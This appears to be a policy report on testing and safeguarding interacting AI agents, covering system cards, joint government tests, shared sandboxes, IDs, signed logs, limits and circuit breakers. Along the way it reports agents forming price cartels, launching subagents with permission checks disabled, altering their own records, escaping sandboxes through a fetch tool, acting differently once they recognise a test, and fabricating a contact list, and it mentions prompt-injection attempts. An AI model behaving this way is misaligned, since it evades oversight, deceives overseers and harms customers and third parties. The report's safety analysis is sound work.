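The combinations of agents most worth testing before a launch are the hardest to arrange, because they mix models from rival developers, who rarely give each other access to unreleased models. No shortcut solves this problem. A developer can test groups of its own agents, but Emergence AI's mixed town suggested that it can't learn everything this way.

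### What developers publish

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a long document that describes how they tested the model. On 26 August 2026, Anderson wrote that system cards contained only two multi-agent evaluations: some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, the simulated business competition in which Claude had formed illegal cartels. Two more system cards came out within the next ten days.

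Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, compares a single agent with two kinds of team on 166 programming tasks. Each task was to rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. Five agents working as peers reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent needed, but they used more tokens. An orchestrator that could create any number of subagents achieved the highest final score.

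These tests measure score, speed and cost, so sabotage among the five agents would have shown up only as a slow or poor result. The most relevant safety finding in the card came from monitoring the model at work inside Anthropic. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model launched subagents with their permission checks turned off in order to finish the user's task.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, includes a section on unintended communication between agents that draws on the Hugging Face attack. In one test, an agent with a browsing task could not reach the internet but could reach a simulated message board, where existing messages encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the improper instructions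 in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs and followed the instructions in none.

OpenAI also examined the models' reasoning on tasks like those that led to the attack. In a sample of Sol's runs, 43% included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them. For Astra, the figure was under 4%, and the model arguably tried to contact them in 0.2% of runs.

This is a real improvement, and the message board is the kind of test that was missing when Anderson wrote his post. But it has only one live agent and a set of prepared messages, so nothing the agent writes can change anyone else's behaviour. It can measure how easily an agent gives in to bad suggestions, but not whether a group of agents would come up with them. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke misbehaviour, so 52% isn't an estimate of how often Sol would misbehave this way in ordinary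 use. The company also admits that its measurements don't cover contact between agents working for the same user in its Codex programming tool, although staff had noticed such contact internally.

Anderson's statement was therefore slightly out of date by early September, but his complaint was still reasonable because neither developer's new test put several live agents together and measured whether they caused harm.

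Good scores are also harder to trust if models recognise tests. According to Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity, the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Groups could make the problem worse, because one agent that recognises a test can tell the others. If each of ten agents independently had a 10% chance of noticing, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did.

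### What governments have tested together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as SIPRI's researchers knew it, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It connects government institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its third joint exercise tested agents. The network first published results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), so the models tested are old.

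Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open one, each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were malicious, such as retrieving someone else's chat history. Others were innocent requests that were risky to carry out, such as posting a file of tweets when one of them contained a password. The tools were simulated, so a mistake could not hurt anyone.

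The larger model behaved safely in 46% of cases on average and the smaller one in 23%. The best results in the network's previous exercise, which tested chatbots, were around 99%. The models and tasks were different, but Seah and colleagues reasonably take the gap as a sign that safety is harder for agents than for chatbots.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led the cybersecurity part, where two open models tried to solve hacking puzzles. The institutes varied the settings to see which ones affected the results. Changing the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference, and raising the token budget above a million hardly helped. The choice of puzzle collection mattered most. For 57% of the puzzles in the easier collection, one model succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others. The fraud and leakage tests ran only once for each model and language, so an individual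 pass or fail means little.

Perhaps the most useful lesson was that automatic grading often differs from human grading. One of the two models used as judges disagreed with human graders in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, depending on the language. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case, they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. This problem is likely to be worse for interaction tests, because a group of agents produces a longer and more complicated record than a single agent.

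In both parts of the exercise, each agent worked alone. The closest thing to an interaction was an instruction planted in a document, which tests an agent's defence against instructions from strangers but not how two agents affect each other. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two of the network's institutes, later tested agents on 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee. They checked whether agents recognised that a password was sensitive and that an outsider should not see internal information. Recognising what an outsider should not see would matter even more if the outsider were another company's agent.

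The network's first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July 2026. It does not cover tests of agents, though many of its recommendations apply to them, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Testing interactions requires both kinds of test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network plans further guidance, with particular attention to what agents can do. That would be progress, but it could still cover agents only one at a time.

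### A sandbox that rivals could share

The neutral sandbox that SIPRI's researchers wanted still seems to be only a proposal, but much of it would be fairly straightforward to build. Its operators could start with models already on sale, which they could use as ordinary customers, and open models that anyone can download. They would need a developer's cooperation only to test unreleased models.

For those, the simplest arrangement is for each model to stay on its developer's servers and exchange text with the sandbox, so nobody has to hand over the model itself. The developer would see the scenario, though, and could train its next model to pass it. A sealed copy on the operator's computers would keep the scenario secret, but the developer would have to trust the operator with its most valuable property. The remote connection is probably good enough for most tests, with sealed copies for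 a few secret ones.

Developers would also want to protect what their agents wrote. Each could receive a full record of its own agent and only the outcomes for the others, under a contract that bars training on rivals' text. Seah and colleagues called their models A to F, which makes it easier for companies to take part but leaves customers unable to tell which results apply to the model they use. The sandbox could instead reveal the models' names after a delay of, say, 90 days, to give developers time to fix the problems. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues that testers should publish their aims and methods and withhold only details that people could misuse, which seems right for the sandbox too.

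Scenarios could start from failures people already understand, such as a crowded job queue, a sale between strangers or three agents with incompatible orders. To make such tests harder, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, recommends adding a malfunctioning agent, withholding a vital fact from one agent, or cutting a communication channel halfway through (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, July 2025). This finds rare failures faster than repeatedly simulating a normal day.

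Simulated test environments need convincing details. In the joint government exercise, a simulated version of the code-sharing site GitHub did not accept common search commands, but agents kept using them. One agent completed a fraudulent application with a fake identity while writing that people should use such simulations responsibly. It may have behaved differently because it treated the task as a simulation in which nobody would be hurt.

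**Measures** should cover the whole group, including who bears the losses and whether any agent alerts a person. Testers also need a baseline for comparison. In the earlier example of ten agents sharing a server, 60 served requests means little until the tester knows that restrained agents would have got 100 served. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing a group with a single agent, a human team, the best possible result and its own past performance. They also want testers to recheck any automatic judge against human graders whenever the task, the models or the connections between agents change.

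The sandbox must also contain the agents. UK AISI had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real systems. The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, restricted internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how the tests were designed. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

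Even a small opening can let an agent act outside a sandbox. Anthropic found that a model with a tool for fetching web pages could use external websites to run its own code outside the sandbox, so the company limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. A shared sandbox would hold agents from several developers, so an escape could harm companies that had no part in designing the sandbox.

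The government institutes look like the best operators because they have experience running joint tests and don't sell models. An industry group might get access to unreleased models sooner, but its members would be evaluating their own and each other's models. Reid and colleagues say that people who look for weaknesses should either be independent of the developers or have incentives to find real problems. A drawback of government control is that a company may not want a foreign government to examine its next product.

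### From simulation to real use

Even a good sandbox can't show for certain whether a system is safe to use. Reid and colleagues therefore propose testing in four stages, each exposing more people to possible harm than the last. If a stage produces a surprising result, the organisation should find out why before moving on.

Suppose a hospital wants agents to manage its operating theatres, with one agent for each surgical team and another for the wards. It starts with **simulations and probing**, using simplified problems, such as two urgent patients and one free theatre. Running these problems over many rounds shows how the agents respond to each other, which a list of separate questions cannot show. The tests are easy to repeat, and mistakes in them don't harm patients. But a simplified problem may leave out whatever causes trouble in practice, such as a surgeon who changes a booking by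 telephone.

In **sandboxed testing**, the agents work under realistic constraints, perhaps in a copy of the booking system with invented patients. The hospital can now see whether they use the tools properly and what happens when the system goes down, but it still can't be sure that the copy matches the real system. Adding detail doesn't always make a simulation more accurate, because each new detail could be wrong.

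Reid and colleagues suggest a safety factor to allow for the mismatch. If 2% of simulated days include a double booking, a hospital that chooses a factor of five should plan for 10% in reality. The idea is sensible, though nobody has much basis for choosing five over two or twenty. It also doesn't work when testers see no failures, because five times zero is zero. It is better to multiply the highest failure rate consistent with the results. After 300 simulated days without a failure, the true rate could still be around 1%, so the hospital would plan for 5%.

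A **pilot** puts the agents to work in, say, one department with extra staff watching. It is the first stage to include real patients and colleagues. But the extra staff may quietly sort out clashes between the agents, and those clashes will return when the staff leave. The hospital could reduce this risk by counting every correction and withdrawing the staff gradually.

**Full deployment with monitoring** is the only stage that can show how often failures happen in normal use. The hospital watches for known problems and gives staff an easy way to report unexpected ones. But it is now learning from harm to actual patients, so this stage is a poor time to discover irreversible failures.

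The hospital has to repeat at least part of the test sequence when the agents change. Reid and colleagues warn that a new tool or a reworded prompt can effectively produce a different agent. Such changes had little effect in the cybersecurity exercise, but it measured whether one agent could solve a puzzle, and a small change in one agent's behaviour may matter more when nine others respond to it. If the supplier replaces the model every three months and a full set of tests takes six, the hospital will never finish testing a model before it is replaced. It could keep an older version for longer, or run a short set of tests for each update and save the full sequence for major changes.

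The method also assumes that one organisation controls every agent. Reid and colleagues deliberately leave out open markets and hostile agents. The hospital can test its own agents in stages, but it can't make an insurer's agent go through a pilot, and it can't find out when the insurer changes its model. For outside agents, the hospital needs the shared sandbox or some protection that works whatever the other agent does.

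### When to tighten or relax a safeguard

A single failure can justify tightening a safeguard if testers can reproduce it and the harm would be serious. Relaxing a safeguard takes much more evidence. About 300 runs without a failure suggest a failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 suggest a rate below 0.1%. These figures apply only to the combinations and conditions that the testers tried.

Suppose a job queue limits each agent to 10 requests a minute, and users want 20. The operator could test the higher limit with groups of current models from several developers, including groups in which one agent misbehaves. If the queue still works well, the operator could raise the limit, but should start with a few users and restore the old limit if the queue slows down.

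Relaxing a rule that a person must approve every release of medical records should require stronger evidence, because nobody can take back a leak. Clean sandbox results would be a reason to try a lighter check on records with little sensitive information. They wouldn't be enough to drop approval altogether, especially if the agents seemed to know they were in a test.

Astra's clean record on the simulated message board is a good reason to expect less trouble from it than from Sol. But that record doesn't justify letting test agents that are supposed to be isolated share a service again, because the board had no live agents that could adapt their messages to persuade Astra.

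Testers should also run each scenario with and without the safeguard. If the failure appears only without the safeguard, they should keep it. If the failure never appears, the safeguard may be unnecessary, or the scenario may be too easy. If the failure happens either way, a stricter version may not help, and the operator probably needs a different safeguard.

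## Which safeguards can be placed on interactions between agents?

Two agents can use the same form and still misunderstand each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a café chain's purchasing agent that sends a coffee supplier's agent an order with three fields: coffee, quantity 18, delivery 03-07-2026. The purchasing agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July.

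Suppose the order the purchasing agent placed on 2 March doesn't arrive on 7 March, so that evening the agent orders again for the next day, and it keeps doing so until a manager notices on 11 March. The supplier's agent reads the new dates, 03-08 to 03-11, as the third of August, September, October and November, which looks like a request for monthly deliveries. With 20 bags to a crate, the café has now ordered 1,800 bags when it needed 18. The supplier's agent buys beans in advance to fill the orders. Agents at other coffee firms notice that importers are running low and start buying early too.

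*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes building "agent infrastructure" for problems like this, meaning systems and shared protocols outside the agents that affect how they deal with the world. This infrastructure can trace actions to someone, shape agents' interactions, or detect and undo harm. Some parts, such as a way for the café to review its own agent's orders, are useful as soon as one firm adopts them, but others, such as agent IDs, do little until other firms recognise them.

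### Who is behind the agent

Under an ID scheme, a registrar could check the café chain's legal identity, much as a bank does with a new customer, and give the chain's agent a secret cryptographic key. The agent would sign each order with the key, and the supplier's software would check the signature before accepting the order. Chan and colleagues would give every running copy of an agent its own ID, because two copies of the same model can have different users. Reid and colleagues want each ID to be traceable to a named person who oversees the agent.

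This mainly helps against impersonation and harm that nobody admits causing. It would not have stopped the coffee orders, which were genuine, but the supplier's staff would have known whom to phone. Payment companies already do something similar. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made a purchase on the cardholder's behalf. So firms can build such a system, but this example isn't evidence of how much harm it prevents.

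A thief can steal a key, and a visible ID can help attackers pick out valuable targets. Any certificate attached to the ID may also be worthless. Chan and colleagues cite a study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. It found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, probably because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal of approval.

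*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering them all in advance. Somebody who meets a troublesome agent plants a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that provides the agent then searches its records for the canary and finds the owner's account. In the paper's tests, simple canaries worked almost perfectly on agents that weren't trying to hide, and canaries based on meaning survived paraphrasing. The method would suit an accident like the coffee orders, but it would not find a thief who runs an open model at home, because no provider would have records to search.

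### Records that both firms sign

The café's log and the supplier's log both show an order for 18. To find out what went wrong, somebody has to combine the two logs and follow the trail to the importers and the other coffee firms.

Reid and colleagues suggest that each firm sign a record of what its agents did and add it to a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each entry in such a log can include a short code calculated from the entry before. If anyone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. The signature prevents the firm from later denying that it vouched for the record, though it doesn't prove that the record is true. Software that the agents can't control should write the log, since some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face altered their own records.

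The log should include both the order and how each agent understood it. Even then, an investigator may not be able to identify a culprit. Reid and colleagues point out that sometimes no single step is decisive, because the harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable. The coffee orders are close to this, since an investigator could fairly blame the form, the agent that kept reordering, or the supplier's failure to query such a large order.

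Records can also stop a false belief from spreading. In mid-2025, an AI Village agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, which others took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, more than eight hours each, while people kept telling them there was no list. Reid and colleagues think a label stating who made the file and on what evidence would have helped. That seems likely, but the agents ignored direct corrections and might have ignored a label too.

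### Limits on what agents may do, and how often

The café could limit its agent to buying coffee from approved suppliers, up to $2,000 a week. If the agent hands part of the job to a subagent, the subagent should receive less authority than the agent has. The software should also check an agent's authority at every purchase. Reid and colleagues describe an imaginary buyer who cuts an agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit.

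Checking each purchase also helps when an agent that isn't allowed to buy something asks another agent to buy it. The café's menu-planning agent can't buy anything, but it could ask the purchasing agent to. The purchasing agent should then check that a person has authorised the purchase, and not treat the menu-planning agent's request as permission.

Limits work better when something other than the agents enforces them. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes small tests in which teams of agents running gpt-6-sol shared a fixed number of commands. Ordinary teams issued between 57 and 72. When agents could see the running total, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four out of five teams still exceeded the limit. Giving each role a fixed quota kept teams within the budget. The paper also reports an earlier set of runs in which an automatic guard made no difference because it tracked a different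 total from the one being limited. Teams in those runs issued 22 to 67 commands against a limit of 20.

The café could easily make the same mistake. A cap of 30 on the quantity field would let the order through, because 18 is below 30 whether it means bags or crates. Allowing only one unfilled order at a time would work better, because it would have stopped the café at 360 bags instead of 1,800.

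An owner can get around a cap on each agent by starting more agents, so the cap should apply to the owner, which requires reliable IDs. Turning off a purchasing agent may not be enough if subagents it launched keep ordering. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown automatically reach every subagent, and that each subagent have an expiry time in case the shutdown signal fails.

### Circuit breakers

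A circuit breaker automatically pauses activity that crosses a set limit. Reid and colleagues favour several levels, from slowing agents to stopping the whole system. In the coffee market, the supplier's software might hold new orders from the café once they exceed three times the café's normal monthly total. If advance sales of beans then doubled within a week, a trading platform could slow all purchases by agents, then halt them if prices kept jumping.

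Pausing interactions is the main protection against a cascade, and the best evidence for it is still the five-second pause that helped end the flash crash of 2010. But the café, the supplier and the importers may not share a platform that could impose a pause.

Separate channels for agents would make pausing them less disruptive. Chan and colleagues suggest routing agents' requests through a dedicated interface, so that a service can close it in an emergency while people continue to use the ordinary website. Hospital staff, for example, could then still order supplies by hand.

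False alarms are a serious problem. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a breaker that trips by mistake on 1% of days. That makes ten false alarms a day across all the firms, or 3,650 a year. If a real cascade happens only once a year, staff will probably learn to press "resume" without checking. The first level should therefore be mild, such as an hour's delay, so that a false alarm does little harm.

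A breaker can also miss problems that develop slowly. The café's agent placed five orders in nine days, which no limit on speed would catch. Agents that can work out the limit may also stay just below it. Reid and colleagues would keep the triggers secret from the participants, but an honest firm would then have trouble planning around them or arguing that a pause was unfair.

### Undoing an order

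The simplest way to undo an order is to delay its effects. The supplier accepts the order but treats it as provisional for a fixed period, during which the café can cancel for free. When the manager notices the problem on 11 March, a one-day period would cover only the last of the five orders. Five days would cover the four repeats, and ten days would cover all five orders. A ten-day period would be little trouble for the supplier here, since it doesn't plan to deliver until July, but it would make no sense for an order of fresh milk.

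An order is harder to undo once other firms have acted on it. The supplier can cancel its bean orders only if the importers agree, and they may already have booked ships. Any coffee already roasted can't be turned back into raw beans. Cancelling many orders at once could also disrupt the market as much as placing them did, so somebody should first check who else would be affected.

Banks already void fraudulent payments, and researchers have built software that returns an agent's system to a saved state. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that infrastructure for agents is less mature in detecting and remedying harm. Businesses may also resist reversals, because sales that might be undone are hard to plan around.

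Easy reversal could also make people careless, because a café that can always cancel has less reason to check its agent's orders. Chan and colleagues suggest handling this as insurers do, by charging a premium or making the user bear part of each loss.

### When instructions conflict

The café's owner may tell the purchasing agent never to run out of coffee, while the accountant tells it never to hold more than a month's supply. The café can settle this conflict by ranking the two instructions and naming a manager to decide exceptions. If the accountant's rule had ranked first and orders on the way had counted as stock, the agent would have stopped reordering much sooner.

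The café and the supplier have no manager in common, so they need an agreement. Reid and colleagues suggest that it define important terms, name an arbitrator and say how to interpret a disputed order. They also suggest that both agents restate a deal before it becomes binding. If the supplier's agent had replied "18 crates, delivery on 3 July 2026", even very simple software could have spotted the mismatch. This may be the easiest safeguard to add to the coffee orders, though it works only if the restatement spells out the units and the month.

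Paliskara and colleagues tested several rules of this kind on teams of agents with different users. In one test, agents working for different researchers shared a computing budget, and the team was given a leader agent with no jobs of its own. In some runs only the leader could start or stop jobs, and in others it only gave advice. Both arrangements improved the results at every team size. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent working for everybody, but the largest teams did not. Teams without a leader probably did worse because no agent took responsibility for setting priorities.

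In the shared software release, the agents received the release manager's order of priority, and the leader announced that the least important fix would have to wait. The clinic had no leader, and each agent there received firmer instructions to book a same-day visit, use information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. The table shows the share of possible value that agents delivered in the release and the share of patients they handled successfully in the clinic.

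| Setting and model | Team, no fix | Team with the fix | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software release, Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 97% | 92% |
| Software release, Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 97% | 93% |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 95.3% | 84.3% |
| Clinic, Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

Most of the improvement in the release seems to have come from the stated priorities. With the list of priorities, Opus 5 teams did about as well without a leader as with one, and so did Sonnet 5 teams if their instructions also told them to drop the last fix. The clinic instructions were partly better advice about booking, which might have helped the single agent too.

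Personal assistants arranging group meals and trips met special requests more often when software blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which a team had ignored one user's special request. With no change, Opus 5 teams met the request in 45.5% of reruns and Sonnet 5 teams in 30.3%. The block raised these figures to 73.1% and 62.3%. Letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference for Opus 5 teams, which met the request in 47.4% of reruns.

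These are large improvements for such simple changes. But each fix suited one setting, and the researchers used AI to refine the instructions, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. Someone must also be able to appoint the leader, and the café and its supplier probably wouldn't accept a shared one. They could both accept the rule about reading messages. If the supplier's agent had sent a confirmation, the café's agent would have had to read "3 July" before ordering again.

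### Different models

The café could have a second agent check each order, using a model from another company to prevent correlated failures. The second agent should interpret the order before it sees the first agent's interpretation, because language models tend to go along with an answer they have already seen.

How much it helps to compare two models' answers depends on how differently the models fail. Reid and colleagues cite a study of over 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Comparing their answers would therefore reveal a problem in only about 40% of such cases. If each question had three wrong answers and the models chose among them at random, they would agree only a third of the time, so much of the benefit of a second opinion is lost.

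The agents that searched for the imaginary contact list also came from more than one company, but the false belief spread anyway. Anderson's advice to use a different model to monitor an agent still seems sensible, but the café shouldn't treat agreement between two models as proof. Software that rejects any date without the month spelled out would cost less and be more reliable than a second agent.

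### A separate economy for agents

People could design the whole market in which agents trade, instead of protecting each deal separately. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents do business. Unlike in a test sandbox, agents could do their real work there.

Such economies differ in two ways. People may build one intentionally, or it may arise spontaneously as more firms adopt agents. And its boundary with the human economy may be permeable, so that trouble passes through easily, or impermeable. The coffee trade could produce all four combinations:

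| | Permeable boundary | Impermeable boundary |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | An exchange built for agents, where deals lead to real deliveries | A trial market with invented money and no coffee |
| **Spontaneous** | Cafés' and suppliers' agents simply start trading over the web | Agents begin swapping credits among themselves that people can't spend |

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto expect that, unless something changes, a spontaneous, permeable agent economy will emerge, in which agents join the ordinary economy. They would prefer one designed intentionally with a controlled boundary, perhaps with a special currency for agents, so that a crash among agents doesn't immediately spread to the rest of the economy.

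On a coffee exchange of this sort, agents might trade all day in credits. At closing time, the exchange would turn the results into real orders. It would hold any that were far larger than usual, including the café's, for a person to check before anyone shipped beans.

No single firm can keep the boundary closed. If a large supplier lets its agents also trade outside the exchange, mistakes can bypass it, and competitors may feel they have to do the same. A completely sealed economy would also be useless because the café needs physical coffee, so the boundary is always a compromise.

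A well-run exchange could still be unfair. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. If agents haggle thousands of times a day, small advantages could add up to a large one for whoever can afford the best model.

### Safety for a group that becomes very capable

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025) gives a further reason to design these markets. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means one system that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills. For example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses them, and together they produce a financial report that none could have written alone. People might not notice when such a group became generally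 capable, because no single model would have crossed a threshold.

This argument relied partly on single agents being unable to finish long tasks, citing time horizons below three hours for most models. Single agents are now much stronger, so a patchwork looks less necessary as a route to general ability. But the OpenAI agents on the message board probably achieved things together that none could have done alone, and the proposed safeguards would be useful even if the hypothesis is wrong.

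The proposal by Tomašev and colleagues has four layers: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring by people and software, and regulation. They acknowledge that the layers need to fail in largely unrelated ways, which would be unlikely if the same AI model ran every check.

Their market would also make bad behaviour expensive. An agent might have to deposit a bond before taking on important work, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Small taxes on each interaction would discourage floods of requests. At a tenth of a cent each, the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's queue experiment would have cost $2,400, but the café's five orders would have cost half a cent, too little to deter them.

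The hardest problem in the proposal is what Tomašev and colleagues call leakage. Agents are valuable because they can affect the real world, but anything that lets them do so also lets them cause harm. People could approve each important action, though a busy market might overwhelm them and a very capable group of agents might manipulate them. Neither paper reports an experiment with a working market of this kind, so it is still unknown how much safety a partly open boundary would provide.

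### Who writes the social contract?

In the coffee trade, SIPRI's "social contract" might include a norm requiring agents to ask before repeating an unanswered order. SIPRI's researchers don't say who should write such norms.

AI developers could train their models to follow norms, which would reach every firm that uses those models. It would also give a few companies a great deal of influence over how everyone else's agents do business. Alternatively, a marketplace could put norms in its terms of use, or the café and its supplier could agree on their own. These firms would know the trade better than the developers, but they might overlook people who aren't party to the deal.

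Agents can write norms too. In the AI Village, they set up a public page for contact with outside agents and revised its conventions when exchanges went badly. This is useful and takes people almost no effort. But the agents in Anthropic's market experiment also made their own norms when they agreed on prices, and customers would have paid more as a result. People affected by a norm should have some say in it, whoever drafts it.

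Getting agents to follow the norms is at least as difficult. A human buyer who breaks the rules may lose a job or a reputation, but Reid and colleagues note that an agent faces no real consequences. Instructions alone are a weak substitute for such consequences. In GovSim, a set of simulations about sharing fish, pasture and clean water, models with neutral instructions usually depleted the resource quickly, although they could have preserved it. An explicit instruction to conserve might help, but an agent that obeyed would lose out to any that didn't.

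Human communities have preserved shared fisheries and pastures through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated offences. Most of these measures could work for AI agents if the penalties fall on the agent's owner. A supplier could demand a deposit from a café whose agent keeps placing bad orders, and eventually refuse to deal with the café. A public record of past conduct would warn other suppliers, provided the café can't erase its history by registering a new agent. A dishonest agent could still build a good record through many small deals and then cheat in a large one.

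Where practical, it is better to make breaking the norm impossible. The supplier's software could refuse a repeated order until the café's agent had answered a question about the first. Chan and colleagues also describe software contracts that automatically release a payment once both sides meet the conditions. These are useful for conditions a computer can check, but someone trustworthy still has to report whether the coffee has arrived and whether it is any good.

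### What the safeguards cost

A complete record of an agent's dealings can reveal a lot about its owner. The café's orders show how busy it is and when it plans to expand, and a personal assistant's orders might reveal an illness. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. An intermediary could hold the owner's identity and release it only for a good reason, such as a legal claim. Cryptography can let an agent prove that it has enough money without revealing its balance. Firms may not need to share raw records. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their detection of fraud by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

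Shared records could also harm competition. If every supplier can see every order, their agents can match prices more easily. Anthropic's agents matched prices using only a public price list. A better design would show each firm only its own deals and let an independent body search the rest after an incident.

A fixed bond, like other compliance costs, is hardest on small firms. Bonds that rise with the size of the order would ease that burden. Whoever runs the ID directory could also favour its own customers or make the directory hard to leave, and IDs that work across several directories would reduce both risks.

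Restrictions can also prevent useful cooperation. In the two-week study by Shapira and colleagues, one agent warned another about a suspicious request, and a strict limit on messages might have blocked the warning. On the coffee form, an agent can send only an item, a quantity and a date, so it can't ask whether 18 means bags or crates. The fixed fields do give agents less room to arrange a cartel or pass on malicious instructions. Such instructions are a real danger, since Reid and colleagues cite 506 attempts at prompt injection within 72 hours on the social network Moltbook. The supplier could allow free-text questions but have a separate agent with no power to buy or sell read them first.

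## Who can require these safeguards?

Many interaction safeguards do little unless the firm on the other side uses them too. A café can cap what its purchasing agent spends, but it can't make a supplier's agent restate an order. Someone with authority over both firms could require it, but when the firms are in different countries, there may be no one with that authority.

Suppose a German wholesaler buys $600,000 worth of refrigerated medicine from a manufacturer in Singapore, and a logistics company in California books the flights. Each firm has its own AI agent. The insulated packaging keeps the medicine cold for 48 hours. The plan is to pack it 4 hours before take-off and get it to Germany 24 hours after take-off, which leaves 20 hours to spare.

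The wholesaler's agent asks for the goods to be ready early in case of delays, so the manufacturer's agent schedules the packing for 20 hours before take-off. Meanwhile, the logistics company's agent finds a cheaper route that takes 34 hours. It asks the manufacturer's agent how long the packaging lasts and gets the correct answer, 48 hours. The table shows how long the medicine would spend in its packaging.

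| | 24-hour route | 34-hour route |
|---|---|---|
| Packed 4 hours before take-off | 28 hours | 38 hours |
| Packed 20 hours before take-off | 44 hours | 54 hours |

Either change alone would have been harmless. Together they exceed the limit by six hours, and the whole shipment spoils.

### Who pays for the medicine?

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. Here, all three agents contributed to the harm in that sense. The wholesaler's agent asked for early packing, the manufacturer's agent agreed and didn't tell the logistics company, and the logistics company's agent changed the route without asking when the shipment was packed. A court could split the loss equally, at $200,000 each, or put most of it on whoever could have prevented it most easily. That may be the logistics company, whose agent only had to ask one more question, but the manufacturer's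 agent could just as easily have volunteered the answer.

The court would first need to know what happened. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, cites a 2025 study of failures in multi-agent systems. The best AI method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. Human experts spent over 30 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases. Newer models would probably do better, but the investigators in that study had complete logs, whereas here three firms each hold part of the record and each has a reason not to share it.

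It also isn't obvious which country's court should decide. A contract can settle this for the firms that signed it, but the manufacturer and the logistics company may have no contract with each other. If the wholesaler wins in Germany, it may still need courts in Singapore or California to enforce the judgment. The developers of the three underlying models could also be defendants. AI Frontiers also raises the question of whether anyone could be criminally liable for what an agent does, and in which country.

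The wholesaler at least knows who its partners are. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, describes Moltbook, a social network for agents. Within days of its launch, it had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, with about 17,000 people behind them. That is nearly 90 agents per person, so someone whose agent causes trouble can abandon it and continue with the others.

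### Powers that stop at a boundary

| Who | What they can require | Where their reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Terms of use, and whatever behaviour it trains into the model | Agents on other companies' models, and open models on private computers |
| Firm that deploys an agent | Contract terms, as a condition of doing business | Partners that can afford to refuse, and strangers |
| Protocol or standards body | The format that compatible agents must use | Anyone who picks a different format |
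| Government | Duties backed by fines, court orders or bans | Firms with no presence or customers in its territory |
| International organisation | Usually nothing directly from a firm | Governments that decline to take part |

A developer can cut off any customer that breaks its rules, but governments can overrule the developer. In June 2026, a US export-control order required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe how, in practice, this disabled the models for every customer. Access returned at the start of July. The order showed how quickly a state can act when it already has the legal power, though it had nothing to do with making agents work together safely.

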